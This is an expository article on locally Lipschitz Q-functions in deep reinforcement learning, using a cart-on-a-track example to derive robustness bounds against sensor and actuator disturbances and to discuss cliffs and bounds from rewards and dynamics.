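# Local Lipschitz bounds on Q-functions for robust deep reinforcement learning

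## What a locally Lipschitz Q-function is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible from its environment. Many of its methods rely on a Q-function, or action-value function, which gives the long-run reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then chooses later actions in its usual way. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input, and locally Lipschitz if such a limit holds in a neighbourhood of a point. If the multiple is small, slightly different states or actions near that point have nearly the same value.

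Researchers train for this property mainly to make agents more robust. Controllers that work in a simulator often perform worse on real hardware. *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2024) attributes this drop to modelling error, measurement error and unpredictable perturbations.

### States, actions and long-run reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$, whose probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that a reward three steps away counts $\gamma^3$ times its face value. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$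 is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursive relation, the Bellman equation, which for a policy without randomness reads

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\big).$$

The value of an action now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next.

Take a cart on a straight track, $s$ metres from a target at zero. A command $a$ shifts the cart by $a/10$ metres, and the reward is minus the distance that remains, $-|s + a/10|$. Let the policy be $\pi(s) = -5s$, which halves the distance at every step, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. From $s = 1$ the policy gives the command −5, the cart lands at 0.5, and the rewards run −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. Their discounted sum is $-0.5/(1-0.45)$, or about −0.91. The Bellman equation agrees: −0.5 now, plus 0.9 times the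 −0.45 that the next state and action have in store. Doing the sum for every state and command gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = -\tfrac{20}{11}\,\big|s + a/10\big|,$$

so a cart that stands still for one step at $s = 1$ has a value of −1.82, twice as bad as one that moves.

### Actor and critic

Nobody can write down the Q-function of a walking robot this way, so agents learn an approximation, a neural network called the critic. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) introduced the algorithm DDPG, in which the agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. Training adjusts the critic $Q_\phi$ to shrink the squared gap between $Q_\phi(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma Q_{\phi'}(s', \pi'(s'))$. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with slowly updated copies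 of the critic and policy networks, $Q_{\phi'}$ and $\pi'$.

With a short list of possible actions, the agent could now compare their values and take the best. Motor torques come in a continuum, though, and chopping them up does not help much: as Lillicrap and colleagues point out, an arm with seven joints and only three settings for each already has 2,187 actions. So a second network, the actor, learns to output a good action directly. Its training signal comes from Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, who proved that the gradient of the agent's performance $J$ with respect to the actor's parameters $\theta$ is

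$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big(\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big).$$

This is the chain rule. The first factor is how the action changes with the parameters, and the second, the action gradient, is how the value changes with the action. For the cart, the policy is $\pi_\theta(s) = \theta s$ with $\theta = -5$. At $s = 1$ the first factor is 1 and the action gradient is −0.18, so the update lowers $\theta$ towards −10, at which the cart reaches the target in one move.

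In practice, the critic's action gradient $\nabla_a Q_\phi$ replaces the true one. Training fits the critic's values, but the actor's update uses only the critic's gradient. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) show in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* that the error in the actor's gradient is at most $L_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error in the critic's action gradient, where $L_\pi$ is a Lipschitz constant of the policy. With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. The bound does not depend on the error in the critic's values.

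On the cart, a critic can have accurate values but badly wrong slopes. Suppose the critic equals the true Q-function plus a ripple, $0.01\sin(100a)$. Its values are then off by at most 0.01, an error most practitioners would be very happy with. But the ripple's slope varies between −1 and 1, far more than the true slope of −0.18. On about 44 per cent of the commands that leave the cart short of its target, the critic's slope has the wrong sign, so the actor would learn to push less hard. Silver and colleagues had already warned that the slope of a critic substituted for the true Q-function may not point uphill.

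Real critics also get the height wrong. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) trained DDPG on two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the returns the policy actually earned over 1,000 episodes, and found that the critic clearly overestimated. Lillicrap and colleagues made a similar comparison and found accurate estimates on simple tasks and worse ones on hard tasks, but the agent still learned good policies on the hard tasks. Errors in height alone therefore need not prevent the agent from learning a good policy. Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate. Their algorithm, TD3, adds a little random noise to the actions in the critic's targets, on the principle that "similar actions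 should have similar value". Narrow peaks have steep sides, so a limit on the critic's slope directly rules them out, though the critic can still be wrong within the limit. For example, a cap of 0.2 on the cart's action gradient would exclude the ripple above but still permit a slope of +0.1 where the true slope is −0.18.

### From slopes to Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepness of the steepest straight line that joins two points of its graph, as Asadi (2020), in *Smoothness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Action Spaces*, describes it. The local version restricts both points to a small region. For a ball $B$ of radius $r$ around some point $x_0$, and with ordinary Euclidean length as the measure of distance, it is

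$$L(f,B) = \sup_{x,\,y \in B,\; x \neq y} \frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

Letting $r$ grow without limit gives the global constant.

For a differentiable function, $L(f,B)$ equals the supremum of the gradient norm on the ball. For any two points $x$ and $y$ in the ball, the mean value theorem gives a point $z$ on the segment between them at which $f(x)-f(y) = \nabla f(z)\cdot(x-y)$, so the ratio cannot exceed $\|\nabla f(z)\|$. This requires the whole segment to lie inside the region, which a ball guarantees. The constant also cannot be smaller than the supremum, because a small enough step along the gradient from any point in the ball gives a ratio arbitrarily close to the gradient norm at that point. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, state the equality for any open set, which is slightly too broad. For example, a function equal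 to 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has zero slope throughout but a positive Lipschitz constant.

Most critics are not differentiable everywhere because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These units put kinks in the function. The cart's true Q-function also has a kink, at the command that lands exactly on the target. Jordan and Dimakis extend the equality to such functions by letting the gradient at a kink be any weighted average of the gradients around it. A weighted average is never longer than the longest gradient in it, so the kinks never raise the constant. *LipBaB* (2021) presents another exact method for ReLU networks and uses the same fact to leave the kinks out of the calculation.

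Definitions of the local Lipschitz constant vary in the literature, and the choice affects its value. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one of the two points at the centre of the region and lets only the other move. For $f(x) = x^2$ on the ball of radius $r$ around zero, this definition gives $r$, while letting both points move gives $2r$, the largest slope on the ball.

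A function's local Lipschitz constant can be far smaller than its global one. The function $f(x) = \tanh(1000x)$ rises steeply from about −1 to about 1 near zero and is almost flat elsewhere. Its global constant is 1,000, but on a ball of radius 0.01 around any point more than 0.02 from zero, its local constant is below 0.00001. Such points make up 98 per cent of the interval from −1 to 1.

*Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) calls a function locally Lipschitz with constant $L$ and radius $r$ if the Lipschitz bound holds on the ball of radius $r$ around every point. Over a whole Euclidean space, this is equivalent to the global property with the same constant, because one can divide the line between two distant points into steps shorter than $r$, apply the bound to each step and add up the results. The local property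 is weaker only if the constant may vary from place to place, or if the balls surround only some of the points. Chen and colleagues mean the second case when they describe local smoothness as a requirement on regions of interest, such as the neighbourhoods of training samples.

### Which slope, and where

A Q-function takes a state and an action, and it can be steep in one and flat in the other. The cart's Q-function changes by 1.82 per metre of position but by only 0.18 per unit of command. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) defines steepness in the state alone, by comparing pairs of states under the same action and taking the worst case over actions. The slopes also depend on units. If one unit of command moved the cart a full metre, the two slopes would be equal, so a gradient norm of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing the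 scale of the inputs and the rewards.

A Lipschitz bound on the true Q-function depends on the environment and the policy, and one can sometimes derive it from the rewards and the dynamics. Training can impose such a bound on the critic network even if the true function doesn't satisfy it. For example, a critic that outputs the same number everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless. For this reason, Chen and colleagues hold that smoothing the critic is justified only if the true optimal value function is Lipschitz.

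A gradient penalty, the most common tool in this area, is a term in the critic's training loss that grows when the gradient norm at a sampled point exceeds a threshold. It constrains the slope only at the sampled points, not throughout the neighbourhoods around them. For example, the function $0.01\cos(200\pi x)$ has zero slope at every multiple of 0.01, but its slope reaches more than 6 in between, so a penalty applied only at those multiples would have no effect. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant on each linear piece of the function, so a bound at one point covers the rest of its piece, but the pieces may be very small. Random sampling over a long training run makes an adversarial pattern like the cosine unlikely, but the penalty still doesn't guarantee a bound on the slope throughout a neighbourhood.

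### What the smoothness is meant to withstand

Disturbances can enter at different places. Memarian and colleagues study noise on observations, such as noise from failing sensors, so they ask for smoothness in the state and ignore the action. Actions can also be disturbed, as when a motor delivers slightly more or less than the command. An action is then safer if nearby actions have similar values than if the value drops sharply around it. Inputs unlike the training data are harder to describe as small disturbances, because the critic may never have been trained on anything close to them.

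Two linked studies from Tongji University address such inputs in goal-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a higher-level policy sets subgoals and a lower-level policy acts to reach them. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GCMR, which is meant to protect the lower level from unseen subgoals and states. It does this indirectly, by limiting the critic's slope in the action, on the reasoning that the lower-level policy will then change steadily during training. The successor method, *HG2P* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), limits the slope in the states and subgoals themselves, partly to improve navigation. Its agent uses the lower-level critic to estimate the distance between landmarks, so a critic that overestimates the value of unfamiliar states makes distant places appear close.

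All this work aims for local rather than global smoothness because the value of acting in the physical world can change sharply. A foot's velocity changes abruptly when it hits the floor, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics of their simulated walkers are therefore not strictly Lipschitz, only smooth between contacts. A global Lipschitz constant is set by the function's steepest point, which the agent may never visit. Forcing the constant down would flatten the critic everywhere, including where real differences in value should guide the actor, and Chen and colleagues warn that overly aggressive smoothing comes at the expense of the main training objective. Memarian and colleagues are more optimistic about local smoothness, citing work on image classifiers in which it improved robustness without reducing accuracy. This is possible for a classifier if examples of different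 classes are well separated, because its output can then change steeply in the empty space between them. Whether a critic has such empty space depends on the task.

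## How a bounded slope limits the harm of a disturbance

A disturbance can lead an agent to choose a worse action, or it can alter the action after the agent has chosen it. A bound on the slope of the Q-function limits the harm in both cases. Below, $L_s$ is the Lipschitz constant of $Q$ in the state for a fixed action, and $L_a$ is the Lipschitz constant in the action for a fixed state. Each constant has to hold only in a neighbourhood that contains the disturbance. The bounds apply to the true Q-function, and a critic's errors weaken them.

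### When the best action stays best

Suppose an agent has a short list of actions and takes the one with the highest value. In state $s$ the best action is $a_1$, and its value exceeds the runner-up's by $\Delta$, the action gap. A sensor error $\delta$ then makes the agent see $s+\delta$ instead. The value of $a_1$ falls by at most $L_s\|\delta\|$, and the value of any other action $a$ rises by at most the same amount, so

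$$Q(s+\delta,a_1) - Q(s+\delta,a) \;\ge\; \Delta - 2L_s\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive when $\|\delta\| < \Delta/(2L_s)$, so the agent's choice does not change. With a gap $\Delta$ of 0.6 and a constant $L_s$ of 3, the agent tolerates any error smaller than 0.1. If the constant holds only on a ball with a smaller radius, the guarantee covers only errors within that ball.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that one action's value falls and the other's rises, both as fast as the bound allows. A change of state that raises every action's value equally does not change the chosen action, however steep the Q-function is. Dividing all values by ten does not change the radius, because it divides both the gap and the Lipschitz constant by ten. Flattening a critic therefore enlarges the radius only if the slope shrinks by a larger factor than the gap.

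Methods that certify an agent's choices differ in how they control the slope and the gap between the top two action scores. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, build a network whose action scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, so the safe radius is at least half the gap. They then train it to copy a teacher's choices while keeping a wide gap. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average a Q-network's output over random noise added to the state. More noise makes the function smoother but narrows the gap, so an intermediate amount works best. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) adds a training term that widens the gap directly.

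### What critic error takes away

The CROP certificate covers the trained network's choice, which may be a bad one. A guarantee that the agent takes the truly best action has to use the gap and slope of the true Q-function and allow for the critic's error. If the critic is within $e$ of the truth throughout the neighbourhood, it can underrate the best action by $e$ and overrate another by $e$. The radius shrinks to

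$$\frac{\Delta - 2e}{2L_s}.$$

In the example, an error of 0.1 cuts the radius from 0.1 to 0.067, and an error of 0.3 leaves nothing.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that wrong choices are most likely where the gap is narrow, but that they also do the least harm there. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) quantifies this for agents that learn the values of states and score actions with a predictive model. If the scores are off by $\Lambda$, the error from wrong actions shrinks like $\Lambda^{1+\alpha/p}$, where $\alpha$ is larger when narrow gaps are rarer and $p$ depends on how the error is averaged. Because the exponent exceeds 1, halving the score error more than halves the error from wrong actions.

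The radius above requires a bound on the critic's worst error, but training mostly reduces the average error. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) constructs a task in which a critic can have an arbitrarily small average error and choose wrongly in very few states, while almost every state has a neighbour within $\varepsilon$ at which the critic picks an action that is wrong for the original state. This happens because the errors occur in narrow spikes, which add little to the average but are close enough together that almost every state is within $\varepsilon$ of one.

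Limiting the critic's slope helps here because it prevents a tall error spike from being narrow. Let $K$ be the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the critic and the true function. In one dimension, away from the ends of the interval, the area under an error spike of height $h$ is at least $h^2/K$. If $K$ is 10 and the average error on a unit interval is 0.001, no such spike can be taller than 0.1. With $d$ inputs, the corresponding volume is proportional to $h^{d+1}/K^d$, so the limit on spike height loosens quickly as $d$ grows and is weak for a robot with a dozen or more state variables.

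### Disturbed actions

Now let the actions be continuous. A policy $\pi$ commands $\pi(s_t)$, but the motors deliver some $\tilde a_t$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, at every step. Write $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$ for the value of a state when nothing disturbs the policy. The return lost over the disturbed run is

$$V^\pi(s_0) - \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\big(V^\pi(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\big(Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - Q^\pi(s_t,\tilde a_t)\big).$$

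The first step adds and subtracts the value of every later state, which changes nothing because the additions cancel in pairs. The second applies the Bellman equation to the delivered action $\tilde a_t$. The result is the performance difference lemma, usually credited to Kakade and Langford. Each bracket in the last sum is at most $L_a\varepsilon$, and the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most

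$$\frac{L_a\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The cart on the track has an action constant of 0.18 and a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a bound of $1.82\,\varepsilon$. If the cart starts at the target, a steady push of $\varepsilon$ in one direction reduces the return by exactly this amount, so no smaller bound could hold in general.

Tracking the state error step by step gives a much looser bound. *CMR* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, bounds the effect of sensor noise this way, and its bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the cart, a position error $x$ changes the next position by $x$ directly and by $-0.5x$ through the command, so the error halves at each step. But a Lipschitz constant has no sign, so the step-by-step calculation adds the two effects, and the calculated error grows by half at each step, to more than 3,000 times its original size after twenty steps.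 The lemma avoids this growth because the Q-function already includes the policy's later corrections.

If the system does amplify errors, the amplification appears in $L_a$ instead. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, prove that even in a smooth environment with a smooth policy, such a bound may not hold for any finite constant. They study imitation, where one policy copies another, and their version of the bound replaces $\varepsilon$ with the average distance between the two policies' actions. If both policies add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to their actions, the noise averages out jumps in $Q$, and $Q_{\max}/\sigma$ can replace $L_a$, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of $Q$. The guarantee then covers the noisy policies, which may perform worse than the originals. In their tests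 on three simulated tasks with three training algorithms, at least seven of the nine policies lost little performance even under heavy noise.

The bound uses the slopes of the undisturbed policy's Q-function at the states the disturbed agent visits. A constant that holds on ordinary training data may fail at those states. The bound can instead use the states the undisturbed agent visits, but then the constant must hold for the disturbed policy's Q-function, and nobody has trained a critic for that function.

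If the critic's slope is at most $L_a$ but its values are off by up to $e$, the loss per step can reach $L_a\varepsilon + 2e$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. A smooth critic with sizeable errors therefore gives no useful guarantee of this kind, though it may still help in practice.

### Noisy observations

Noise on the observations reaches the environment only through the action. If the agent sees $s+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, and the policy has Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, the action moves by at most $L_\pi\varepsilon$. Putting this into the previous bound gives a loss of at most

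$$\frac{L_a\,L_\pi\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The cart's policy multiplies the position by −5, so a sensor error of up to one centimetre shifts the command by at most 0.05 and lowers the Q-value by at most 0.09.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, prove a bound of the same form, with the smoothness of the rewards and transitions in place of $L_a$. They note that a policy with a large constant may still be robust, since the bound is only an upper limit. They measure how much transitions change by total variation, which is at its maximum for any two different certain outcomes, however close they are. This makes the bound infinite for a deterministic system like the cart.

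Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, bound the loss without assuming that the environment is smooth. If rewards never exceed 1 in size and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state, the loss is at most $2L_\pi\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $L_\pi\varepsilon$ is 20,000, compared with $100\,L_a$ in the bound above. The comparison is rough because $L_\pi$ measures changes in probabilities in one bound and changes in actions in the other, but a modest slope in the action clearly makes the bound much smaller.

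### A smooth Q-function whose policy jumps

None of the observation bounds above helps if the policy jumps, which can happen even when the Q-function is smooth. For example, let $Q(s,a) = s\cdot a$, with $s$ and $a$ both between −1 and 1. The slopes in $s$ and $a$ are at most 1 in magnitude, but the best action is 1 for any positive state and −1 for any negative one, so the greedy policy jumps at zero and $L_\pi$ is infinite. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a similar example, with a reward $c\cdot x$ whose best direction flips when $c$ changes sign.

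The jump does little harm. At $s = 0.05$, a sensor error of −0.1 makes the agent choose −1, which lowers the value from 0.05 to −0.05. An error of size $\varepsilon$ can flip the choice only if $|s|\le\varepsilon$, and the flip lowers the value by $2|s|$, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$.

The same holds for any Q-function that is smooth in the state. Let $a^*$ be the best action at $s$ and $a'$ the best at $s+\delta$. Moving from $s$ to $s+\delta$ changes the value of each action by at most $L_s\varepsilon$, and $a'$ is at least as good as $a^*$ at $s+\delta$, so $a'$ is worse than $a^*$ by at most $2L_s\varepsilon$ at $s$. By the performance difference lemma, an agent that acts greedily on the optimal Q-function therefore loses at most $2L_s\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, with no condition on the policy. This bound is the best theoretical reason to want a small slope in the state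 when actions are continuous.

One can also give up a little value to get a policy that doesn't jump. Suppose the action in the example rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 as $s$ goes from −0.2 to 0.2. The policy's Lipschitz constant is then 5, and the worst loss in a single decision is 0.05. For finite lists of actions, Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth environment always has such a policy. It chooses actions at random, giving higher-valued actions higher probability, and halving the permitted loss doubles the limit on its slope.

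*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) shows the tradeoff between smoothness and reward in networks trained to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. The unconstrained policy reversed the torque across sharp boundaries. Capping the policy's Lipschitz constant at 4 blurred these boundaries and lowered the final reward only from −153 to −157, but a cap of 3 harmed performance. The pendulum is a harder case than $s\cdot a$ because its Q-function, like the unconstrained policy, is not smooth. *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function* (2023) finds that the optimal value jumps along one line of states, the path the pendulum follows under full torque.

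### Cliffs

Such jumps raise the most serious objection to training for a bounded slope. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge where safe ground is worth 10 and a fall is worth 0. Because the true value jumps at the edge, any continuous critic must be wrong by at least 5 right beside it. The slope limit determines how far the error spreads. With a limit of 50 per metre, the critic takes at least 20 centimetres to get from 10 to 0, and with a limit of 5 per metre it takes at least two metres. Over that distance it must undervalue safe ground, overvalue the space beyond the edge, or both. Worse, a gentle slope makes the radius $\Delta/(2L_s)$ look large at the edge, where the true safe distance is zero.

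Sudden drops in value are common, though many are small. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, show that they arise whenever an agent with deterministic motion earns a reward $r$ for reaching a goal. A state one step from the goal is worth $r$, and a state slightly further away is worth at most $\gamma r$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the drop can be as little as one per cent. They suggest measuring the slope only between points at least a set distance apart, so that small drops do not make it infinite. They tested an exploration algorithm that requires a Lipschitz constant on a task in which a swimmer heads upstream, and it earned the most reward when the constant was close to this coarse slope.

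In *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, Banjanin and Burden (2017) simulated a two-legged body and found that the optimal value can jump or kink where both feet touch or leave the ground at the same moment. Without dry friction, contacts at separate moments generally leave the value smooth. The states where it is not smooth usually fill no volume, but Banjanin and Burden warn against ignoring them because a gait in which $n$ feet land together can divide the states into as many as $(n!)^k$ closely packed smooth pieces after $k$ cycles.

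The usual reply is that training constrains only the neighbourhoods of visited data. Chen and colleagues rely on this for their walking robots, averaging the smoothness term over the transitions in the replay buffer. This defence is fair when the agent stays away from the cliff, but weaker when good behaviour runs along the edge or early exploration has filled the buffer with falls. Where the penalty lets the critic be steep, the guarantees above rightly become weaker.

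The share of the state space that lies near an edge, where the best action changes, also depends on the edge's shape. Two actions' values usually cross along a whole line or surface, and the volume of states within $\varepsilon$ of it shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues estimate that states with a neighbour within $\varepsilon$ whose best action differs fill a volume of order $\varepsilon^d$ in $d$ dimensions, which would be negligible, but this estimate fits isolated points rather than lines or surfaces.

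Bukharin and colleagues observe that policies that are optimal in a non-smooth environment tend to be fragile, so a smoother policy may do better when the agent faces disturbances. On the ledge, a robot with an uncertain position should value the last stretch of safe ground less, because it may already be over the edge. If the uncertainty is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average value falls across the edge with a maximum slope of $10/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. A limit of 5 per metre therefore suits a robot whose position is uncertain by about 80 centimetres, while a limit of about 400 per metre suits one whose position is known to within a centimetre.

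## Deriving a bound from rewards and dynamics

The guarantees above take the slopes $L_s$ and $L_a$ as given. For the true Q-function, one can sometimes bound them from above using how steeply the reward changes and how quickly the dynamics drive nearby states apart. If discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards faster than the trajectories from those states separate, the discounted reward differences add up to a finite slope.

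A second cart is simple enough to test every formula on. One unit of command now moves the cart half a metre, so $s' = s + 0.5a$. The reward is $-|s'|$, the discount factor is 0.99 and the policy is $a = -ks$, where $k$ sets how strongly the cart corrects its position. Each step of the policy multiplies the distance to the target by $\rho = |1-0.5k|$, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = -|s+0.5a|\,\big(1+\gamma\rho+\gamma^2\rho^2+\dots\big) = -\frac{|s+0.5a|}{1-\gamma\rho}.$$

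The slope in the action is $0.5/(1-\gamma\rho)$, and the slope in the state is twice that. The action slope is 0.99 with $k=1$ and 4.59 with $k=0.2$, because the weaker policy takes longer to correct the effect of a bad action and loses reward throughout. None of the papers below uses this system, so it provides an independent check on their formulas.

### The standard bound on the state slope

Suppose that when an agent takes the same action in two states a distance $d$ apart, the rewards differ by at most $L_r d$ and the next states lie at most $L_P d$ apart. If transitions are random, each next state is a probability distribution, and the distance between distributions is usually measured with the Wasserstein distance. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a paper on learned models of an environment, defines this as the smallest average distance that probability must move to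 turn one distribution into the other. Two certain outcomes 3 centimetres apart have a Wasserstein distance of 3 centimetres. If the cart's motor adds the same random noise everywhere, shifting the start by 3 centimetres shifts the whole distribution by 3 centimetres, so the noise does not affect $L_P$.

The Wasserstein distance also equals the largest difference between the two averages that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce. A function with constant $L$ therefore has averages over the two sets of next states that differ by at most $L\,L_P\,d$. This is the fact that the derivation needs. The optimal Q-function obeys the Bellman equation

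$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Start from the guess $Q_0 = 0$ and repeatedly put the current guess into the right-hand side, which converges to $Q^*$. If a guess has a state slope of at most $L_n$ for every action, its maximum over actions does too, because a maximum of several functions cannot change faster than the fastest of them. The next guess then has a slope of at most $L_{n+1} = L_r + \gamma L_P L_n$. Unrolling this gives

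$$L_r\big(1 + \gamma L_P + (\gamma L_P)^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P} \qquad \text{if } \gamma L_P < 1.$$

The bound does not depend on how abruptly the optimal action changes with the state. An agent that starts in a slightly different state could always copy the actions that were best from the original state, so its optimal value falls by no more than the return lost by copying them.

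For the second cart, $L_r$ and $L_P$ are both 1, and the bound is 100. The true slope of $Q^*$ is only 1, because the best policy ($k=2$) reaches the target in a single move. If the motor limits commands to size 1, however, the cart needs 200 steps to reach the target from 100 metres away, and an extra metre of distance lowers the reward at nearly every step. The slope of the optimal value there is about 86.5, and it approaches 100 further out. The constants $L_r$ and $L_P$ are the same with or without the limit, so no smaller bound built from them and $\gamma$ alone could hold for both carts.

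Opinions differ on how restrictive the condition $\gamma L_P < 1$ is. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) restates the bound for tasks that change over time and calls the condition mild. Gelada and colleagues call it relatively strong, which is more accurate for robots. Under this condition with $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance between nearby states can grow by at most about one per cent per step, whatever the action. Gelada and colleagues add that the condition is unnecessary if episodes end after a finite time, since the series then has finitely many terms. But the sum can still be too large to use. With $L_P = 1.1$ and episodes of 100 steps, it is about 57,000 times $L_r$.

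Shortening the time step does not help, because $\gamma$ must then move closer to 1 for the agent to look equally far ahead. *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems* (Cho and Kim, 2024) gives the continuous-time version, in which the discount rate has to exceed the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. A robot that acts 50 times a second with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a discount rate of about 0.5 per second, while a weight balanced on a one-metre rod tips away from upright at a rate of about 3.1 per second. The condition therefore fails by a wide margin for such a robot if it falls over when left alone, even if a good controller would keep it standing.

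### When the policy is fixed

An actor-critic agent usually learns the Q-function of its current policy, and the maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to $Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))$. This term changes with the next state directly and also through the policy's response to it. As Maran and colleagues recount, Rachelson and Lagoudakis proved in 2010 that $Q^\pi$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)} \qquad \text{if } \gamma L_P(1+L_\pi) < 1,$$

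where $L_r$ and $L_P$ now cover changes in the state and the action together. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta relied on the same constant in 2015, in work on policies that vary smoothly with their parameters. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, set the two cases side by side: $\gamma L_P < 1$ suffices for the optimal Q-function, while a fixed policy must itself be Lipschitz and satisfy the stricter condition.

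Maran and colleagues argue that few real tasks satisfy this condition. It would require a discount factor well below 1, dynamics that bring all states closer together under identical actions, or a policy that barely depends on the state and so has little control.

*Policy-aware* constants relax the condition somewhat. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) measures sensitivity to the state (superscript $s$) and to the action (superscript $a$) separately. Under the policy, one step can then stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $\kappa = L_P^s + L_P^a L_\pi$, and the slope of $V^\pi$ is at most

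$$L_V = \frac{L_r^s + L_r^a L_\pi}{1-\gamma\kappa} \qquad \text{if } \gamma\kappa < 1.$$

For the second cart, the condition is $0.99\,(1+0.5k) < 1$, which holds only for $k$ below about 0.02. At $k=0.02$, the bound on the action slope is 5,000, while the true slope is 25. At $k=0.2$, there is no finite bound, although the true slope has fallen to 4.59. The bound gets worse as the policy gets better at correcting errors, because each correction enters the bound as a further disturbance.

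One can avoid this by measuring the dynamics with the policy built in. Gelada and colleagues give a lemma of this kind, which replaces $L_r$ and $L_P$ with the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the transition under the policy. For $k = 0.2$ both constants are 0.9, and the lemma gives a slope of 8.26 for $V^\pi$, which is exact. This approach requires knowing how the policy and the dynamics act together, which cannot be worked out from separate limits on each.

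The lemma wrongly assigns the same constant to $Q^\pi$. At $k=2$ the policy takes the cart to the target from anywhere, so the reward under the policy is always zero and the lemma's constant is 0. But $Q^\pi(s,a) = -|s+0.5a|$ has a state slope of 1, because the Q-function holds the first action fixed and the policy can't correct for a change in the state until the next step. Treating the first step separately gives a valid state bound, $L_r^s + \gamma L_P^s L_V$.

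### Bounding one coordinate at a time

A robot's state has many coordinates, and one can bound the slope in each of them separately. Memarian and colleagues do this for the optimal Q-function, with a reward that depends only on the state and has a slope of at most $L$. Their theorem compares two small changes to coordinate $i$: one made now, and one made a step later. It requires that the first change the expected reward at any later time by at most $C$ times as much as the second, for every coordinate. With $N$ coordinates, the conclusion is

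$$\|\nabla_s Q^*(s,a)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{N}\,L\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma C)^k = \frac{\sqrt N\,L}{1-\gamma C} \qquad \text{if } \gamma C<1.$$

In a one-dimensional system without randomness, $C$ can be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the optimal policy.

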